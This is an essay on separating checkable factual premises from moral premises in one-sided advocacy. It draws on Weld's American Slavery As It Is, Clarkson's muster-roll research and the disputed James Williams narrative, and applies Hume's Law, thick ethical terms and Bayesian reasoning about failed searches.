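# Checking the factual premises of one-sided moral arguments

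## How abolitionists built cases that readers could check

Moral advocacy, which tries to win people over to one side of a moral question, usually relies on factual premises that advocates choose and word to persuade. A careful reader therefore has reason to distrust the overall picture, but anyone can check many of the individual facts against evidence the advocate does not control, such as a port's crew lists or a dated newspaper. Can a judge, such as a minister of state in 1788 or an AI system asked to weigh a campaigner's case, accept those facts without accepting the advocate's picture?

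Two campaigns against slavery are good test cases because their organizers expected disbelief and planned for it. In May 1787, a mostly Quaker committee formed in London to end the British slave trade, which shipped captive Africans across the Atlantic for sale. Thomas Clarkson, a 27-year-old deacon who had given up his prospects in the Church, collected its evidence. The committee sought to end only the trade. In *The History of the Rise, Progress, and Accomplishment of the Abolition* (1808), Clarkson recalled telling a clergyman at Monmouth that the plan did not include freeing the slaves already in the West Indies. Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807.

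The American campaign attacked slavery itself, which was still legal across the Southern states. In 1839 the American Anti-Slavery Society, in New York, published *American Slavery As It Is*, a thick compilation of testimony and newspaper extracts. Theodore Weld, an antislavery lecturer resting a damaged voice, made it with his wife, Angelina Grimké Weld, and her sister Sarah Grimké. Prince notes in her summary of the book that both sisters had rejected the upper class of South Carolina.

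### The Southern newspapers

Abolitionists already had plenty of reports of cruelty, but Northern audiences did not believe them. In an April 1839 letter quoted in Lanosga's *Behold the Wicked Abominations That They Do* (2022), Sarah Grimké complained that people everywhere told her slaves were "well treated". The society had long told its lecturers to "prove all things", according to Bunk's *Circulating the Facts of Slavery*, and Weld's book was the most thorough attempt to do so.

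Theodore Weld began by looking for witnesses. In November 1838 he sent a form letter, printed by lithography, asking leading abolitionists around the country for the names and addresses of people who had lived in the South and would describe what they had seen. Thomas (1950), in *Theodore Weld*, reports that he especially wanted ministers, editors, teachers, lawyers and physicians. He had a new reason to be careful, because the American Anti-Slavery Society had just withdrawn *The Narrative of James Williams*, a pamphlet whose truth an Alabama editor had challenged. The response to his letter disappointed him.

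Most of the evidence came from discarded Southern newspapers. The New York Commercial Reading Room subscribed to scores of them, kept them on file for a month and then sold them, and Weld arranged to buy them. At home in Fort Lee, New Jersey, the sisters cut out advertisements for runaways, trial reports, court decisions, legislative speeches and anything else that could serve as evidence against slavery. Thomas quotes Weld as saying that they did this for six months, averaging more than six hours a day. When the household later counted the newspapers bundled in the attic, they stopped counting at twenty thousand.

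The compilers sorted the extracts by subject, into food, hours of work, clothing, housing and punishment. Civil War Encyclopedia's *American Slavery As It Is* reproduces the part on iron collars, chains and gags, where Weld explained that printing each advertisement in full would take up space and tire the reader. He instead printed the words that described the irons, with the advertiser's name and the newspaper's name and date. Shortened advertisements are easier to misuse, but readers who doubted one could use the reference to find the full text.

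Weld explained why readers could trust the book in a notice at the front, dated 4 May 1839. He wrote that most of the facts came from slaveholders, who were unlikely to invent stories that disgraced themselves, and he printed their names and residences. Most of the newspapers would be kept at the society's office, 143 Nassau Street, and he invited anyone who found the atrocities incredible to come and read them.

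Weld then listed the gaps. The compilers did not think to keep the original newspapers until the work was well advanced, so some could not be recovered, though they still had nearly all of them. Every extract named its newspaper, but a few had no date because someone had copied them out before a book was planned. Weld estimated that these were probably less than a thirtieth of the whole. He also withheld the names of some witnesses who still lived in slave states, where publication would have exposed them to "popular fury".

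For readers far from New York, these admissions were probably more useful than the invitation. Someone in Ohio could not easily visit Nassau Street, but he could see which extracts were dated and which witnesses were named, and so judge how much of each item he was taking on Weld's word alone. When a witness was unnamed, he had to take nearly everything on Weld's word.

Below the notice, the society's executive committee appealed for more testimony. Correspondents it did not know had to name a respectable person who could vouch for them. The committee also asked people to write even if others had already reported similar things, because it valued corroboration as well as new horrors.

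At least one abolitionist used the references much as Weld must have hoped. He wrote to the *Emancipator*, an antislavery newspaper, that he liked to tell the book's stories to slaveholders he met while travelling. When they called the stories lies, he would pull out the book and give them names, places and dates from Southern papers. He clearly enjoyed doing this, so he was not a neutral reporter of how well it worked. Thomas puts the book's sales at more than a hundred thousand copies within a year. The novelist Harriet Beecher Stowe told Angelina that she kept it in her work basket by day, according to the Library of America (2023).

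### Crew lists, witnesses and a chest

Clarkson had a harder job because the slave trade went on at sea and along the African coast, and most of the people who had seen it still made their living from it. He started on the Thames, where he boarded a ship that traded in African wood and ivory and then a slave ship, the *Fly*. He especially looked for informants who had no financial stake in the trade, and he made it a rule to write down every conversation afterwards. Later in 1787 he went on to Bristol and Liverpool.

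Clarkson's most solid source was muster rolls, the crew lists that an Act of 1747 obliged shipowners to keep. Breward explains in *Crewing the Bristol Slave Trade* that their purpose was to record a levy on seamen's wages, which paid for the relief of injured sailors and of dead sailors' families, so nobody had drawn them up with abolition in mind. Clarkson got copies from the Liverpool custom house and made others himself in the Merchants' Hall at Bristol. The rolls gave each man's name, former abode or service, date of entry, and whether he had died, been discharged or deserted. From them Clarkson could work out how many seamen the trade killed.

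Clarkson also used the rolls to check his witnesses. The fullest example is the death of Peter Green. At Bristol, an officer of the slave ship *Alfred* told him privately about the murder of Green, a steward, on a Liverpool ship in the Bonny River, on the African coast. Alexander Falconbridge, a surgeon who had made four slaving voyages, had heard much the same at Bonny from the king and local traders. At Liverpool, Clarkson found the ship and questioned a crewman, who grew evasive. The next day he looked up the muster roll, which recorded that Green had died on 19 September 1786, about three and a half months into a year-long voyage.

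Clarkson made no progress for some weeks, until a seaman named George Ormond came to complain about his own treatment. Ormond had sailed on the same ship, and he described how the captain and both mates had flogged Green for two and a half hours. Clarkson checked the roll again and found Ormond and two other men he had named. He also told Ormond about the crewman who had said he remembered nothing. Ormond got that man talking in a public house, while Clarkson stood on a chair in the dark room next door and listened through a small window as the man admitted the whole story. Another shipmate, Patrick Murray, later gave the same account under cross-examination.

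The roll could confirm the name, the ship and the date, but for the flogging Clarkson relied on details that recurred in accounts he had heard from separate people at Bristol and Liverpool. All of this comes from the narrative he published some twenty years later. Readers can still check some of the records he used. Bristol's muster rolls for 1754 to 1794 survive in a merchants' archive, according to Discovering Bristol's *Personal stories*. Discovering Bristol also reproduces part of the 1787 roll of the *Ruby*, the ship on which the surgeon James Arnold served. Arnold swore a statement for Clarkson before the city's chief magistrate.

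Clarkson could also be suspicious of facts that suited him. At Bristol he saw two sloops fitting out for Africa and heard that the larger was to carry seventy slaves and the smaller, a former pleasure boat for six people, thirty. He suspected that his informants were feeding him an absurd story so that he would publish it and discredit the cause. So he measured both vessels and asked a friend to get the builder's figures, which nearly matched his. He sent several other friends to inquire separately, and they all came back with the same answer. Custom-house papers later confirmed that both sloops had cleared for Africa. In the smaller one, each captive would have had four square feet of floor and two feet eight inches of headroom.

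People willing to testify in public were much harder to find than documents. Clarkson considered raising money so that one ship's surgeon would not have to sail again, but decided it would look like bribery and make the man's evidence worthless. On a tour of the southern counties in 1788, he travelled about 1,600 miles and spoke to 47 people whose evidence might have helped. Only nine agreed to testify to the official inquiry, according to Wisbech Museum's *Thomas and John Clarkson abolition and peace timeline*.

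Clarkson could show objects even when witnesses refused to appear. He bought handcuffs, leg-shackles, a thumbscrew and a *speculum oris*, a surgeon's tool for wrenching open a locked jaw, in a Liverpool shop. The seller told him the *speculum* was for captives who refused to eat. Clarkson wrote that anyone could imagine slavers chaining their captives, and that he bought the irons to show that they did. He kept such things in a wooden chest about two feet long, along with African cloth, seeds and other goods that he used to argue that Britain could trade with Africa in produce instead of people. The chest is now in the museum at Wisbech, his home town, and Coleman, Gleba and Kraamer describe in *From West Africa to Wisbech* how laboratory analysis has provided evidence about where and how weavers made the textiles.

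Early in 1788 Clarkson took his papers and specimens to the prime minister, William Pitt, who had doubted his claims about the deaths of seamen and the riches of Africa. Pitt turned over more than a hundred pages of the copied rolls. By Clarkson's account, Pitt gave up his doubts about the seamen and said that nobody could ever disprove the facts in the documents if Clarkson had copied them fairly. Pitt now had to trust only Clarkson's copying, not his opinion of the slave trade, and a clerk with access to the originals could have checked the copies.

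Clarkson used muster rolls to trace what had happened to more than 20,000 sailors. Museum and teaching pages often state that he interviewed them, including Wisbech Museum's *Thomas Clarkson* and Age of Revolution's *Thomas Clarkson's campaign chest*. But in a footnote in his own book, Clarkson wrote that his inquiries in London, Bristol and Liverpool had given him the *names* of over 20,000 seamen on various voyages, and that he knew what had happened to every one of them. Many of those men were dead. He did also talk with sailors, almost daily at Liverpool. Since he counted by voyage, the same man may appear more than once. The rolls are arguably better evidence than interviews would have been, because a roll covers everyone who sailed, while an interviewer meets only the survivors who are willing to talk.

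### Selection and framing

The Grimké sisters searched twenty thousand newspapers for facts adverse to slavery, so they did not collect facts that pointed the other way. By Weld's own account, the book held only a tiny fraction of the atrocities they found. This kind of selection produces filtered evidence, which is true evidence chosen because of the conclusion it supports. A collection of filtered evidence can mislead even if every extract in it is accurate.

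Witnesses can also select what evidence they give. James Thome, a friend of Weld's from Kentucky, wrote that he had seen so few cases of cruel treatment there that his account might suggest cruelties were rare. He knew of many cases at second hand, but Weld had asked only for what people had seen themselves. The rule was sensible and would have kept out much rumour, but it left Thome, an honest man, with only testimony he was reluctant to give. Thomas judged that Weld was scrupulous about the trustworthiness of his evidence, all of which was on one side, and thought "Slavery's Excesses" would have been a more accurate title.

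Framing is the wording, order, emphasis and comparison through which an advocate presents the facts. A master who advertised for a runaway mentioned the iron collar so that strangers would recognise the man. Weld printed the same words unchanged in a part headed "Tortures of Slaves", where readers met them as evidence against slavery. Elsewhere the framing is open argument. In *Objections Considered*, the book's second half, Weld, Grimké Weld and Grimké pointed out that slaveholders used the language of livestock ("stock", "increase", "breeders") and claimed that slaveholders treated their slaves worse than their animals. A reader can look up the vocabulary, but no single newspaper could establish the claim about treatment, because it generalises over millions of lives.

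Both campaigns were open about which side they were on. Weld's title page quotes Ezekiel on "wicked abominations" and names an antislavery society as the publisher. Clarkson opened his history with imagined scenes of a mother searching for her stolen children and a village in flames, and called the slave trade "one mass of iniquity". Readers can therefore tell which side the evidence was chosen to support, but not how much the advocate left out.

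Defenders of the slave trade also filtered their evidence. Mr Norris, a former slave-ship captain, told Clarkson at Liverpool that Africans often kidnapped one another for sale. Months later he came to London as a delegate for the Liverpool merchants and, by Clarkson's account, didn't tell the Privy Council committee examining the trade about the kidnapping. The committee heard the merchants' witnesses first, and some members nearly concluded that the trade was a blessing to Africa.

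A careful judge can accept that a named man advertised on a certain date for a runaway in an iron collar, because he can read the advertisement in the newspaper. He can leave open how common such collars were, and whether masters in general treated people worse than cattle, until he has evidence beyond what Weld selected. A machine could conceivably make the same distinction, and it could read all twenty thousand newspapers rather than only Weld's cuttings.

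## Separating factual premises from moral ones

Weld opened his book by asking the reader to act as a juror. The question, he wrote in the Introduction, was "not one of law, but of fact", namely what condition the slaves in the United States were in. A few lines later he asked a different question, whether slavery is good, bad or indifferent as a condition for human beings. He submitted this one "without argument" because he thought every reader would answer it the same way.

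Weld's readers could learn from old newspapers what slaveholders did, but not whether they had any right to do it. Anyone checking Weld's case therefore has to separate its factual premises, which state how things are or were, from its moral premises, which state what is right, wrong, good or bad.

### Weld's argument, premise by premise

The Introduction contains two arguments. One condemns slavery however kindly a master behaves:

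1. Masters in the United States hold 2.7 million men, women and children as slaves.
2. They hold them by force and fear, though the slaves have committed no crime.
3. They take the slaves' labour for life and pay nothing for it.
4. It is a grave wrong to do this to a person.
5. So American slavery is a grave wrong.

The first three lines are factual. Weld thought everybody already knew them, and a slaveholder could have confirmed most of them. The fourth line is the moral premise. Weld never states it in this form, but he asks readers to supply it when he tells them to imagine a stranger seizing them and forcing them to work unpaid in a field until they die.

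Weld needed his twenty thousand newspapers for the other argument, in which he promises to prove that masters overwork and underfeed their slaves, often lock pronged iron collars round their necks, and frequently flog them and rub red pepper into the cuts. To conclude from this that slavery is wrong, a reader needs two moral premises. The first is that nobody may treat a person like this. The second is that an institution is itself wrong if it lets masters do so often and go unpunished. Without the second, a reader could believe every extract in the book and conclude only that the law should punish bad masters.

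The philosopher David Hume had complained about missing premises of this sort a century earlier. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he remarked that writers on morals use "is" and "is not" for a while, then suddenly switch to "ought" and "ought not". He asked them to explain the new relation and give a reason for it. Philosophers now call the logical point Hume's Law. *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Pekka Väyrynen's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states it as the requirement that, trivial cases aside, a valid argument for an evaluative conclusion must have evaluative content somewhere in its premises.

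In Weld's argument, for example, a reader who believes that some people may rightly own others could accept the first three lines and reject the conclusion without contradicting himself if the fourth line were missing. Hume went further, holding that when we examine a wilful murder we find only passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, and that we find the vice only when we look at our own disapproval. The reconstruction doesn't depend on that theory, because someone who thinks the wrongness of slavery is as real as any physical fact still has to list it among the premises.

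Weld thought he could leave the premise out because no man on earth really disputed it. If anyone denied that slavery was a curse, he suggested clanking the chains in the man's ears, telling him they were for him, and giving him an hour to get his wife and children ready. The man would certainly turn pale, but he could dread slavery for himself and still approve of it for others. In 1837, two years before Weld's book, the South Carolina senator John C. Calhoun told the Senate in *The “Positive Good” of Slavery* that slavery was a positive good. Weld's answer to anyone who held such a view was that "his lips libel his heart". But if every denial is treated as insincere, nobody can check the claim that everyone agrees.

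Weld's own evidence also counts against the claim. In his replies to objections, he quotes a Virginia legislator, Summers, who said in 1832 that the slaveholder never dreams that the command to do as he would be done by covers slaves. Such a man accepts the rule but denies that it applies to the people he owns. Weld's opponents therefore probably rejected the premise that slaves count as persons in the same way as the reader and his family, which is narrower than the moral premise Weld thought universal.

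Defenders of slavery could also conflate "is" and "ought". In 1845 James Henry Hammond, a planter and former governor of South Carolina, published two letters addressed to Thomas Clarkson, according to the catalogue entry for Hammond's *Two letters on slavery in the United States*. In *Letter to an English Abolitionist*, Hammond expected Clarkson to object that man cannot hold property in man, and replied that man can and in fact does. But the abolitionist's "cannot" meant "may not", so Hammond was answering a moral claim with a fact that nobody doubted.

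### Five kinds of factual premise

Factual premises differ in the evidence they need, and Weld's book has examples of at least five kinds.

Some premises report a particular event. John M. Nelson, a native of Virginia, told Weld that as a boy he tried to whip a young man named Ned, who held his arms to stop him. Nelson's father then tied Ned up and handed his son fresh switches as the old ones wore out. To establish such an event, we need a witness or a record made at the time, preferably with a second, independent source, as well as a name, a place and a date. Nelson supplied the names, but he was unsure of his age ("perhaps fourteen or fifteen") and of Ned's offence, which he thought was leaving a bridle in the wrong place.

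Some factual premises state a rate, as when Weld writes that masters "often" use iron collars. To check such a claim, a reader needs the number of cases over some period, the number of slaves among whom they occurred, and a sample not chosen for its cruelty. It would also help to know what Weld meant by "often", since he and a critic could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether the word applies.

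Claims about causes are harder to check. To test Weld's claim that unlimited power makes people cruel, a reader needs to compare people with and without such power, or the same people before and after they got it. Weld gave several before-and-after cases. The emperor Nero wept when he first had to sign a death warrant. Donna Sophia d'Almeydra, a merchant's wife in Mozambique, used to plead for the slaves but later sentenced them herself and watched the punishments. These cases are better evidence than a list of tyrants, but Weld chose them because the people in them changed for the worse. He also got the Mozambique story from a writer who got it from a naval captain, who got it from d'Almeydra's husband.

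Legal and institutional facts are usually the easiest to check. Article 273 of the Louisiana Civil Code made the slave "entirely subject to the will of his master", and a South Carolina statute let an owner clear himself by his own oath if a slave came to harm with no white person present. To check claims like these, a reader needs the text of the law and proof that it was in force at the time. Court records would show how judges applied it. The text alone establishes what owners could do without being punished, but not how many of them did it.

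The remaining kind of factual premise concerns states of mind, such as Weld's claim that slaveholders regarded their slaves as animals or merchandise and not as human beings. A checker has to infer these from what people did and from what they wrote when they were not trying to persuade anyone. Weld quoted an 1814 letter in which Thomas Jefferson said that few people had doubted that slaves were as legitimate a kind of property as horses or cattle. He presented it as proof that slaveholders thought of slaves as brutes, but that is a stronger claim, since a man can believe he rightfully owns someone and still regard him as human. Weld's explanation of why masters flew into rages also contradicts the claim. He said that they did so because slaves had wills and resisted, and that only small children and idiots get angry with sticks and stones, which implies that the masters knew they were dealing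 with people.

Many sentences mix several kinds of claim. Weld wrote that slaves often had front teeth torn out or broken off so that they could be recognised if they ran away. His sentence contains claims about an event (somebody removed the teeth), a rate (often) and a purpose, which is a state of mind. An advertisement for a runaway with two missing teeth is good evidence that the teeth were missing. It is weaker evidence that a master removed them, and may be no evidence of why. A reader, or a program that extracts claims from a text, has to split such a sentence into its separate claims before checking it.

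### Words that describe and condemn

The factual and moral parts are harder to separate when Weld writes that masters treat slaves with "barbarous inhumanity". Philosophers call words such as "barbarous" and "cruel" thick terms, a label from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Someone who calls an act cruel condemns it and also describes it, since not every bad act is cruel, while someone who calls it bad does little more than condemn it. Williams said that thick concepts are guided by the world and also guide action. Even "overworked" is slightly thick, because it implies a standard of how much work is too much.

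Thick terms might offer a way round Hume's Law. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that if an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect, then it is rude, because that is what "rude" means. Calling an act rude also condemns it, so an evaluation seems to follow from a description alone. If the same held for "cruel", Weld could derive his verdict from the facts of the floggings alone. The usual reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is to try the argument on a word whose values one rejects. By the same reasoning, an overt sexual display is lewd and therefore bad in some way, but plenty of people accept the description and see nothing bad in the display. Foot's defenders can answer that a word may still apply even if we refuse to use it, just as a dried plum is a prune whatever we call it. The usual reply doesn't quite refute Foot, but it makes it doubtful that Weld could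 manage without a moral premise.

This reflects a dispute about whether the describing and condemning parts of a thick term can be separated at all. Simon Blackburn thinks they can, and that moral criticism depends on it. His example is men who call grown women "cute". A critic wants to grant that the women look childlike and unthreatening but object to the admiration, and Blackburn thinks she can do so only if the two are separable. A better example here is Nelson's description of Ned's holding his arms as "the height of insolence". An abolitionist will want to accept that Ned held his arms but deny that he was wrong to.

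Williams thought the two parts could not be separated, and Hilary Putnam (2004) gives the plainest argument for that view in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*. R. M. Hare, an earlier defender of separation, had suggested that the descriptive part of "cruel" was something like causing deep suffering. Putnam replies that surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel, while someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel without causing any obvious pain. He adds that "deep suffering" isn't neutral either. In his view, people can apply "cruel" to new cases only if they can imagine themselves into the moral outlook behind the word.

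Defenders of separation can reply, as Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka proposed in 2009, that the meaning of a thick term may specify only the general type of feature that makes an act good or bad, and leave open which features those are. People then need moral judgement to apply the word, as Putnam says, but its factual and moral parts remain distinct. This seems to show that Putnam's examples don't settle the question, though it doesn't prove that every thick term works this way.

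This dispute matters less for checking a single act than for counting cruel acts. Putnam argues that no neutral formula covers every cruel act, but a fact-checker can describe one act without such a formula. Even Putnam could say what Nelson did to Ned without using the word "cruel". Counting is harder because it requires a list of what to count, and a list of collars, gags and floggings would miss the sale of a child away from its mother, which causes no physical injury.

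### A wording both sides would accept

One practical test is to replace each word that condemns or excuses with an account of who did what to whom, using what, and for how long, and then ask whether a committed opponent would accept the new wording as a fair statement of what is at issue. The opponent need not agree that it is true.

Nelson wrote that he "undertook to correct" Ned. "Correct" is also a thick term, but it favors the opposite side, because it implies a fault and a right to punish it. An abolitionist would have said "torture". Nelson and the abolitionist could both accept that Nelson struck Ned with switches, while Ned was tied, until welts covered his back. A checker can investigate that claim, but no record will settle whether Nelson had any right to do it.

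Weld used a version of the test against his opponents. When slaveholders protested that they treated their slaves well, he replied that this was "not testimony but opinion", because a witness reports facts and does not grade his own conduct. He added that masters counted as good treatment what they would have called abuse if anyone had done it to their friends. The distinction is sound, and it applies to his own witnesses too. One of them, the Rev. Phineas Smith, gave his "deliberate opinion" that working slaves in the South got less compassion than working oxen in the North. By Weld's rule this isn't testimony either, so a reader should set it aside and look for what Smith reported seeing during his four years in the South.

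For some words, the test changes the argument. In the Introduction, Weld mocks the idea that a man who robs you every day would be too tender-hearted to kick you, and concludes that masters must be lying about their kindness. That factual conclusion rests partly on the moral word "rob", which a slaveholder would never have accepted because the law gave him the labour. Both sides could agree that masters took the labour and paid no wages. In that wording, the joke is much weaker evidence, since men who pay their horses nothing may still feed them well, and Weld himself complained that slaveholders fed their horses far better than their slaves.

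In *Objectivity and the Science/Ethics Distinction*, Putnam doubted that people who disagree about values ever agree on the facts, and asked "when and where" a Nazi and an anti-Nazi had done so. The challenge is fair, because Calhoun and Weld did not differ only about values. Calhoun also claimed that slavery was indispensable to the peace and happiness of both races, which is partly a claim about causes. But the test only requires the two sides to agree on which statement they are disputing, and enemies can often do that. Putnam's other worry, taken from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, is harder to answer. The choice of description often decides the moral question, as when we call the same woman "impertinent" or "unstuffy", so a neutral wording may leave out just what a sensitive observer would have noticed. A checker should therefore keep the original sentence next to the neutral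 one.

The test is easiest to pass when nobody disputes the moral premise. Defenders of the British slave trade said that it trained seamen the navy would need in wartime, and Clarkson said that it killed them. Both sides assumed that Britain should not waste its sailors' lives, and they agreed on what "died" meant. Their dispute was almost entirely about facts, which may be why the muster rolls were enough to persuade Pitt about the seamen.

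Even here, the deaths alone were not quite enough to justify abolition. A merchant could have accepted the rolls and proposed better food and milder captains. Clarkson also needed the premise that the trade itself caused the deaths and that no reform would prevent them. That is a claim about causes, so evidence could bear on it too. The argument did not mention the Africans, so Clarkson could put it to people who would never have granted the premise Weld thought too obvious to argue for.

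## What makes a factual premise checkable

A claim is checkable if someone can test it against evidence the advocate does not control. For example, anyone with access to the Liverpool muster rolls could test the date Clarkson gave for the steward Peter Green's death. Many claims in the abolitionist literature, including true ones, were much harder to test, and one book that looked very easy to test turned out to be full of false names.

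### What a checker needs

The claim has to be specific. If a campaigner writes that masters are brutal, hardly any record could show that he is wrong. Weld wrote that James R. Green had advertised in the *Beacon* of Greensborough, Alabama, on 23 August 1838 for a runaway named Squire, who had a chain round his neck locked with a house-lock. A record could show that Weld got the newspaper, the date, the advertiser or the chain wrong.

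A checker also needs to know where the evidence came from and who passed it on. Three people passed on Weld's Mozambique story, and any of them could have embellished it.

The source also has to survive until somebody looks for it, and outsiders have to be able to see it. Weld tried to ensure both by keeping his newspapers at the society's office. A document can survive for a century in a ministry's files and still be useless to outsiders because they can't see it.

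Independence is the hardest condition to judge. Evidence is independent if the advocate could not have shaped its contents. The muster rolls qualify because they are records of a wage levy. Testimonials that a publisher collects for his own book are not independent, even if respectable people sign them. Three newspapers that copy a story from one another count as one source.

How fully a premise meets each of these conditions depends on who is checking it and when. For example, a planter in Alabama could check a claim about his neighbours in an afternoon, while a reader in Boston could not check it at all.

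Whether a claim can be checked does not determine whether it is true. Readers tend to give checkable claims some credit even if nobody ever checks them. They have a reason to, since an author who prints names and dates risks being shown to be wrong, but that risk is small if nobody is likely to check.

It matters who checks a premise. A checker with a stake in the answer may stop as soon as he finds what he hoped for, but an opponent often searches harder than a neutral person would. A biased checker's finding is most useful when he reports enough for someone else to repeat the search.

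### The James Williams narrative

*The Narrative of James Williams*, the pamphlet whose withdrawal had made Weld so careful, seemed to meet most of these conditions. Williams, a fugitive, reached New York on 1 January 1838 and dictated his life to the Quaker poet John Greenleaf Whittier. He said he was born in Powhatan County, Virginia. In his account, his master, George Larrimore, moved 214 slaves to Greene County, Alabama, and took Williams along, promising to bring him back to his wife and children. Larrimore went home without him. Williams was made to work as a driver, whipping other slaves on the orders of a violent overseer named Huckstep. He ran away when he was threatened with 250 lashes, and he described walking north through the woods for months. He named seventeen slaveholders, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Narrative of James Williams*.

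The American Anti-Slavery Society was distributing the book by 15 February, which left little time to write to Alabama and wait for an answer. Susanna Ashton, a professor of English, writes in *Re-collecting Jim* (Commonplace, 2014) that the Society sent a copy to every member of Congress.

The abolitionists interviewed Williams, found him intelligent and candid, and printed testimonials saying so. The literary scholar William Andrews, in a passage in Documenting the American South's *Narrative of James Williams, an American Slave*, writes that they had no way to test his facts and "could only test the man himself".

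On 29 March J. B. Rittenhouse, who edited the *Beacon* in Greene County, called the book a "gross fiction". He pointed out that no planter of the name Williams gave had recently moved to the county, nobody had recorded the arrival of 200 slaves, and no one called Huckstep lived there. He also thought some of the dates and distances were wrong. James Birney, answering for the Society, argued that it would be "saying too much for the powers of the man" to suppose Williams had invented such a story (quoted in Santamarina 2019, *Fugitive Slave, Fugitive Novelist*). This was a guess about Williams's imagination and did not address the dispute over who lived in Greene County.

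Rittenhouse had a stake, since the book accused slaveholders in his own county. But the Society could have answered much of his attack by producing one resident named Huckstep, and after months of inquiry it had not done so. Wingert, in *A “Doubtful Character”*, quotes Whittier as writing by September that the cause needed "no support of a doubtful character", though he still believed most of the story. On 25 October the Society's executive committee stopped publication and told its agents to stop selling the book. By then Williams had left for England, where the abolitionists had offered him safe passage in exchange for his story, and nobody could find him to question him.

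Modern accounts differ on what the Society concluded. Ashton writes that the Society admitted it could not authenticate the narrative. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama, the Society's committee found that Williams had made false statements but never called the book a fraud. Most later scholars went further and treated Williams as an impostor who had perhaps never been a slave.

Hank Trent, an independent scholar, finally identified James Williams in *Narrative of James Williams, an American Slave* (2013), using runaway advertisements, court cases, census records and estate inventories that nobody had connected with the book. Williams's original name was Shadrach Wilkins, and he had been a slave in Essex County, Virginia, and then in Dallas County, Alabama. In his narrative, he changed both counties and his owners' names, with good reason, because the authorities in Virginia had implicated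 him in a plot to poison a neighbouring planter. They hanged two other slaves, and Wilkins was lucky to end up in Alabama.

Wilkins also hid what he did after escaping in October 1835. He joined a man named James B. White, who posed as his master, sold him, helped him get away and then sold him again somewhere else. They shared the money. The scheme collapsed in Baltimore in April 1836, when White sold him to a slave trader and Wilkins confessed. His owner's family got him back and sold him, and he ended up in New Orleans. In January 1837 he escaped again by posing as a waiter on the steamer *Henry Clay*, which took him up the Mississippi. To hide all this, he said he had made a single escape, on foot, in the autumn of 1837. Trent's annotated edition reprints documents on the poisoning trial and the recapture in Baltimore, so readers can check Trent's claims as well.

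According to Ashton, Trent showed that the core of the narrative was true. That is right if the core is that a real slave suffered in Alabama and escaped. But Wingert concludes from the same research that Williams fabricated much of the book, and Trent's publisher describes the book as a fictionalized story based on Williams's life. Williams invented the kind master's broken promise, which may have been the most useful part of the book for abolitionists because it suggested that even a favoured, obedient slave could not rely on his master's word.

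The interviews had failed as a check. The Society reported that Williams seemed to have no idea he could make money from his story, but he had spent months making money by posing as a slave for sale, and he was presumably good at it.

### What a failed search shows

Rittenhouse's search nearly refuted the claim that a planter named Larrimore had brought 214 slaves to Greene County. It was much weaker evidence against the claim that the author had been a slave in Alabama. Most readers, friendly or hostile, judged the two claims together.

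A failed search is strong evidence against a claim only if the search would probably have found some trace had the claim been true. Let *d* be the probability of finding a trace if the claim is true, and suppose that the search would find nothing if the claim is false. When the search finds nothing, the odds on the claim are multiplied by 1 − *d*. A county editor would be unlikely to miss a new planter with 214 slaves, so *d* for Larrimore's arrival might be 0.95. A reader who began 80 per cent sure of his arrival (odds of 4 to 1) would be about 17 per cent sure (0.2 to 1) after Rittenhouse's report. Huckstep's threat of 250 lashes was a spoken remark on a plantation. Even if he made it, the chance of finding a record was close to zero, so finding none barely changes the odds that he did.

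The claim that Williams had been a slave falls somewhere between these. Wingert notes that fugitives with something to hide routinely changed names, dates and places. Suppose that half of genuine fugitives in Williams's position would have disguised their owners' identities, and that an impostor's story would never match the county's records. The failed search halves the odds that Williams had been a slave, so our reader goes from 80 per cent to about 67. These numbers are only illustrative, and somebody who thought disguises were rare would drop further. Nobody could reasonably conclude from the absence of a Larrimore in Greene County that Williams was never a slave without an opinion about how often real fugitives lied about such things.

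A claim that fails a check may therefore be refuted or merely unverified, which is why machine fact-checkers usually have a separate label for "not enough evidence". A checker refutes a claim by finding something incompatible with it, or by finding no evidence where a true claim would almost certainly have left some. Otherwise the claim is unverified, and the reader should believe it about as much as before. Much of what Williams wrote about floggings in Alabama is still unverified. Showing that he was a slave there makes his account more believable, but it does not confirm any particular flogging.

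False names also do more harm than missing ones. If Williams had said he was withholding the names of the planter and the county, readers would have known they could not check the story, and Rittenhouse would have had nothing to look up. By giving false names, Williams sent every honest checker to the wrong county, where the records seemed to prove he had lied. The abolitionists only partly learned this lesson. According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama, later narratives changed the names of the people involved, which made the narratives harder to discredit but also harder to verify.

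### A runaway notice in the *Charleston Courier*

In August 1838, while the Society was still trying to rescue Williams's book, a small abolitionist newspaper in Maine, the *Advocate of Freedom*, began to print "Recollections of Slavery by a Runaway Slave". It withheld the narrator's name. A gentleman identified only as "J" had taken down the story, and another, identified only as "A", had sent it to the editors. "A" assured readers that "J" had repeatedly read the manuscript back to the young narrator and cautioned him to state only simple facts. This was poor provenance, because readers had to trust two men they knew only by their initials.

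But the narrator gave the real names of his owners. He came from Four Hole Swamp, outside Charleston, where a Widow Smith and then her son owned him. David Cohen later owned him and had him whipped in the Charleston workhouse. His next owner, John Fogle, hired him out to a railroad company. The narrator hid on a train to Charleston, and a ship's steward smuggled him to Boston.

Some 170 years later, Ashton searched runaway advertisements for him. She started with the *Charleston Mercury* from July 1837 to June 1838 and found nothing. If she had stopped there, the narrative would have failed a reasonable check. But in the *Charleston Courier* of 11 December 1837, she found John Fogle offering a reward for "his fellow Jim". Fogle wrote that Jim grew up at or near Four Hole Swamp, that A. W. Smith's agent had sold him to David D. Cohen, and that Fogle had recently bought him from Cohen.

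The match is convincing because it is so detailed. Many men called Jim must have run away in South Carolina in the 1830s, but it is hard to believe that two came from the same swamp and passed through the same owners in the same order. In principle an abolitionist with a copy of the *Courier* could have built a false story around the notice, but he would also have needed to know about people it does not mention. For example, the narrator mentioned a neighbour called Elias Road, and an Elias Rudd bought land at Four Hole Swamp in 1814.

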